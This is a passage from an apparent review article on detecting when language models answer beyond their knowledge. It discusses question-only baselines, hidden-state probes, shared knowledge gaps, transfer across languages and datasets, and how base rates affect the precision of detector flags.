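- Incomplete answer keys. One dataset asks which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Right answers to such questions often count as wrong, so the classifier learns to flag every question about someone's field.
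- Topic. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, recognising a history question is enough for a fair guess at the result.
- Question type. Llama 3 8B got 73% of the yes/no questions in the Mintaka dataset right, but only 40% of those that ask for a number.

To limit these shortcuts, they removed some question types or tested the classifier on topics absent from its training data. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3 8B, with differences calculated before rounding.

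| Dataset | Question alone (AQE) | Hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Mintaka, new topics, no yes/no or number questions | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Explain, original | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

On the original ParaRel questions, a program that used only the question text came within 0.06 of the score of a probe that read Llama's hidden states. Both scores fell on new topics, but the question-only score fell further, which widened the gap. On Explain, where the task is to describe a person, book or event, the gap shrank from 0.15 to 0.07 on new topics, so the hidden states added little there.

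The subtraction is approximate and can remove too much or too little. If a model has learned less history than science, its hidden states may correctly encode this, but AQE attributes all of that signal to the question. sBERT may also fail to encode that one footballer is famous and another obscure. A larger model would encode this, so some of what remains after the subtraction may still be question-side information. Using a second large model as the comparison is a stricter test. When Kadavath and colleagues did this, a predictor built from one model forecast another model's results almost as well as a predictor built from that other model.

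### A dataset of unanswerable questions

Seo and colleagues make a related criticism of SelfAware, a dataset that Zhangyue Yin and colleagues published in 2023 to test whether models know what they don't know. A model has to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" That question is labeled "unanswerable" for every model or person, however much they know about mountains. To sort the questions correctly, a model therefore needs reading comprehension rather than knowledge of its own gaps.

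The criticism is fair about the dataset's name and purpose, and it applies equally to tests that use invented names or nonsense questions. Spotting an unanswerable question is still useful, since a model that answers one confidently will mislead people.

### Asking for one word

Seo and colleagues propose adding "You must answer in only one word" to the question and using the probabilities of the most likely first tokens as the confidence score. They reason that a few probabilities carry less information about the topic than a hidden state with 4,096 numbers, so a detector has less opportunity to learn shortcuts.

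The one-word instruction also changes what the first token measures. When asked to explain *Breaking Dawn*, a novel in the *Twilight* series, Llama normally starts by repeating the title. It started by repeating the subject for 84.5% of the test questions in Explain, and that first token can have a high probability whether or not the model knows anything about the subject. With the one-word instruction, it did this for 12.1% of the questions. The most likely first token for *Breaking Dawn* became "Tw", the start of "Twilight", which the model could only get from memory.

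On ParaRel questions about new topics, the instruction raised the AUROC of the confidence score from 0.60 to 0.73, compared with 0.70 for hidden states. Combining the two gave 0.76. On the original ParaRel questions, confidence with the instruction scored only 0.69, compared with 0.89 for hidden states, but much of that 0.89 came from the questions' topics. The method did worse on long answers, scoring 0.62 on new topics in Explain.

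The confidence score also reflects some question-side information. For example, a yes/no question leaves only two likely first words, which affects the probabilities whatever the model knows. Seo and colleagues don't calculate AQE for this score, so the evidence for the score is that its performance changes less between sets of topics.

### Gaps that models share

Predictions from the question alone work partly because different models lack many of the same facts. Aijaz and colleagues compared which facts from Arabic Wikipedia five models didn't know. They measured the overlap between pairs of models with the Jaccard index, which is the number of facts that both models lack divided by the number that at least one lacks. For models from different families, the overlap was between 0.75 and 0.91, compared with 0.16 to 0.61 for the facts that they knew.

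Much of this contrast is arithmetic. Suppose two models each lack 90% of the facts, independently of each other. Then 81% of the facts will be missing from both models and 99% from at least one, so the overlap between their missing facts is 81/99, or 0.82. Only 1% of the facts will be present in both models and 19% in at least one, so the overlap between the facts they have is 1/19, or 0.05.

Aijaz and colleagues make the same comparison with chance. In Arabic, the overlap in missing facts was 0.07 to 0.29 above chance, or 1.1 to 1.6 times the chance level. The overlap in known facts was 5 to 12 times the chance level. By this ratio, knowledge is shared more strongly than ignorance, despite the paper's title, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*.

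One model's gaps can still help predict another's. If a tester flags every fact that one model lacks, 76–99% of those flags are also right for a model from another family. But any given model lacks 67–93% of the facts, so flagging every fact would already be right most of the time. Flagging only the first model's gaps is right 4 to 22 percentage points more often.

Within one model family, smaller models share nearly all of the larger models' gaps in knowledge. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 lacked 98% of the facts that the 31-billion version lacked. A tester could therefore use the larger model's failures to predict failures in the smaller one with few mistakes, without testing the smaller model.

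Shared gaps also make it harder to interpret the probes in the same study. A linear probe applied just before the answer separated known facts from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95, depending on the model. Question length alone reached at most 0.58 and the popularity of the subject at most 0.60, so neither explains the result. But Aijaz and colleagues didn't report a control for topic. They also didn't test whether one model's hidden states predict another's gaps, so the probe may be detecting that a question is obscure for models in general. The test was also easier than real use, because it left out facts that a model got right only some of the time.

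Another result in the study depends on an answer key, which a working system wouldn't have. Aijaz and colleagues simulated a gate that lets Gemma 4 12B answer a question only if a first sampled answer is correct. In Arabic, the gate cut confident wrong answers from 90.3% of questions to 1.6%, while right answers fell only from 8.5% to 6.9%.

### When a clue in the question is useful

Whether question-side information is a flaw depends on what the tester wants to find out. It is a legitimate basis for deciding when to run a web search, and using it takes little compute. If models usually fail on questions about minor figures in Arabic Wikipedia, a program can search whenever such a question comes up. The program doesn't need access to hidden states, and it can flag confident errors that agreement tests miss.

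A detector's reliance on topic is a flaw if a researcher presents its score as evidence that a model can sense its own ignorance. It also causes practical problems when the questions change. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that is weak in history but has learned about Abraham Lincoln. A detector that relies on topic will flag the model's answers about Lincoln as unreliable, even when they are right. After further training on history, the detector may keep flagging the model's history answers even though most are now correct.

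A tester can tell the two kinds of information apart by keeping the questions fixed and varying the model. A detector that reads a model's own state should score a fact differently for a model that has learned it than for one that hasn't. The difference was small when Kadavath and colleagues compared two models and much larger in Dingeto's unlearning experiment.

### New languages, datasets and conversations

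A detector that has learned something general about ignorance should keep working when the language or the format changes. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested this with six models, using 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation. Their detector is a small neural network that reads changes between layers, attention patterns and token probabilities. These are its average AUROCs:

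| Model | English to English | Arabic to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ALLaM 7B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Each column heading gives the training language, then the test language. Phi-4-mini's detector performed almost as well after transfer in either direction, while SILMA's became worse than guessing in both. Aya's transferred well from English to Arabic but poorly from Arabic to English. A tester can't assume that a detector will transfer just because another model's did. The method also rescales the measurements separately for each language, so it needs a batch of answers in the new language, labeled or not, before it can classify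 any of them.

Alansari and colleagues also tested how well detectors transfer between two Arabic datasets, a translated TruthfulQA and HalluScore. For four of the six models, a detector trained on TruthfulQA did better on HalluScore than one trained on HalluScore itself. With Phi-4-mini, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.72. But the reported scores for this model imply that only about nine of its 206 test answers were right, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

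A model's admissions of ignorance don't carry over reliably between languages either. Aijaz and colleagues found that, among facts Llama 3.1 8B didn't know, it admitted doubt in at least one of eight answers for 51.5% in Arabic and 5.0% in English.

*PARALLAX* tested how well DRIFT transfers between datasets in the same language. When trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluBench, DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.31, so it usually ranked faithful answers as more suspect than unfaithful ones. When trained on HaluEval, it reached 0.73, but this is weaker evidence of transfer because HaluBench contains HaluEval questions.

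Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained linear probes on true and false statements such as "Paris is in Italy", then put the statements into scripted conversations with two eight-billion-parameter models. The probes worked well on short conversations that ended with the statement but poorly when a few unrelated remarks followed it, because their only input was the hidden state at the end of the text.

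Results on longer conversations improved greatly when each one ended with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained a falsehood. A phrase asking it to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came just from ending every conversation in the same way. The models hadn't generated any of these statements, so the experiment tests whether probes can find a falsehood in a text, not whether they can tell that a model is guessing.

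### How many flags are right

A detector that transfers perfectly can still be far less useful in one setting than in another, because the share of correct flags depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the answers that lie beyond a model's knowledge and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. This is what happens with 1,000 answers:

| | 5% beyond the model's knowledge | 40% beyond the model's knowledge |
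|---|---|---|
| Answers beyond its knowledge | 50 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 320 |
| Answers within its knowledge | 950 | 600 |
| False alarms | 95 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 84% |

In general, if *b* is the share of answers beyond the model's knowledge (the base rate), *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

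The detector and its AUROC are the same in both columns. At the lower base rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1% for 80% of the flags to be correct. Unflagged answers, by contrast, are more reliable at the lower base rate, where about 1% of them are beyond the model's knowledge, compared with 13% at the higher base rate.

These hit and false alarm rates are also optimistic. Under the bell-curve model used for foils, they correspond to an AUROC of 0.93. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Under the same model and at the same false alarm rate, its hit rate would be about 44%. Only 19% of its flags would then be correct at a base rate of 5%, compared with 75% at 40%.

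Benchmarks can hide this problem because many contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. At that 50% base rate of wrong answers, 89% of the first detector's flags would be correct. The figure would be 99% on facts as obscure as those in Aijaz and colleagues' collection, where the base rate can be 90%, but flagging every answer would be correct 90% of the time.

The base rate of ignorance can also be much lower than the base rate of error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* asked models to choose between two scientists and separately tested the two facts that each choice depended on. One Claude configuration supplied both facts correctly for 76% of the questions but still chose wrongly on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors. Across the models, missing both facts accounted for at most 5.5% of errors. Even a perfect error detector would therefore mostly flag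 answers for which the model had at least one of the facts.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the program does with a flagged answer. At a base rate of 5%, a program that runs a web search after each flag would make 95 unnecessary searches to catch 40 answers beyond the model's knowledge, which may be acceptable. A program that withholds every flagged answer would suppress 95 answers within the model's knowledge to stop the same 40.
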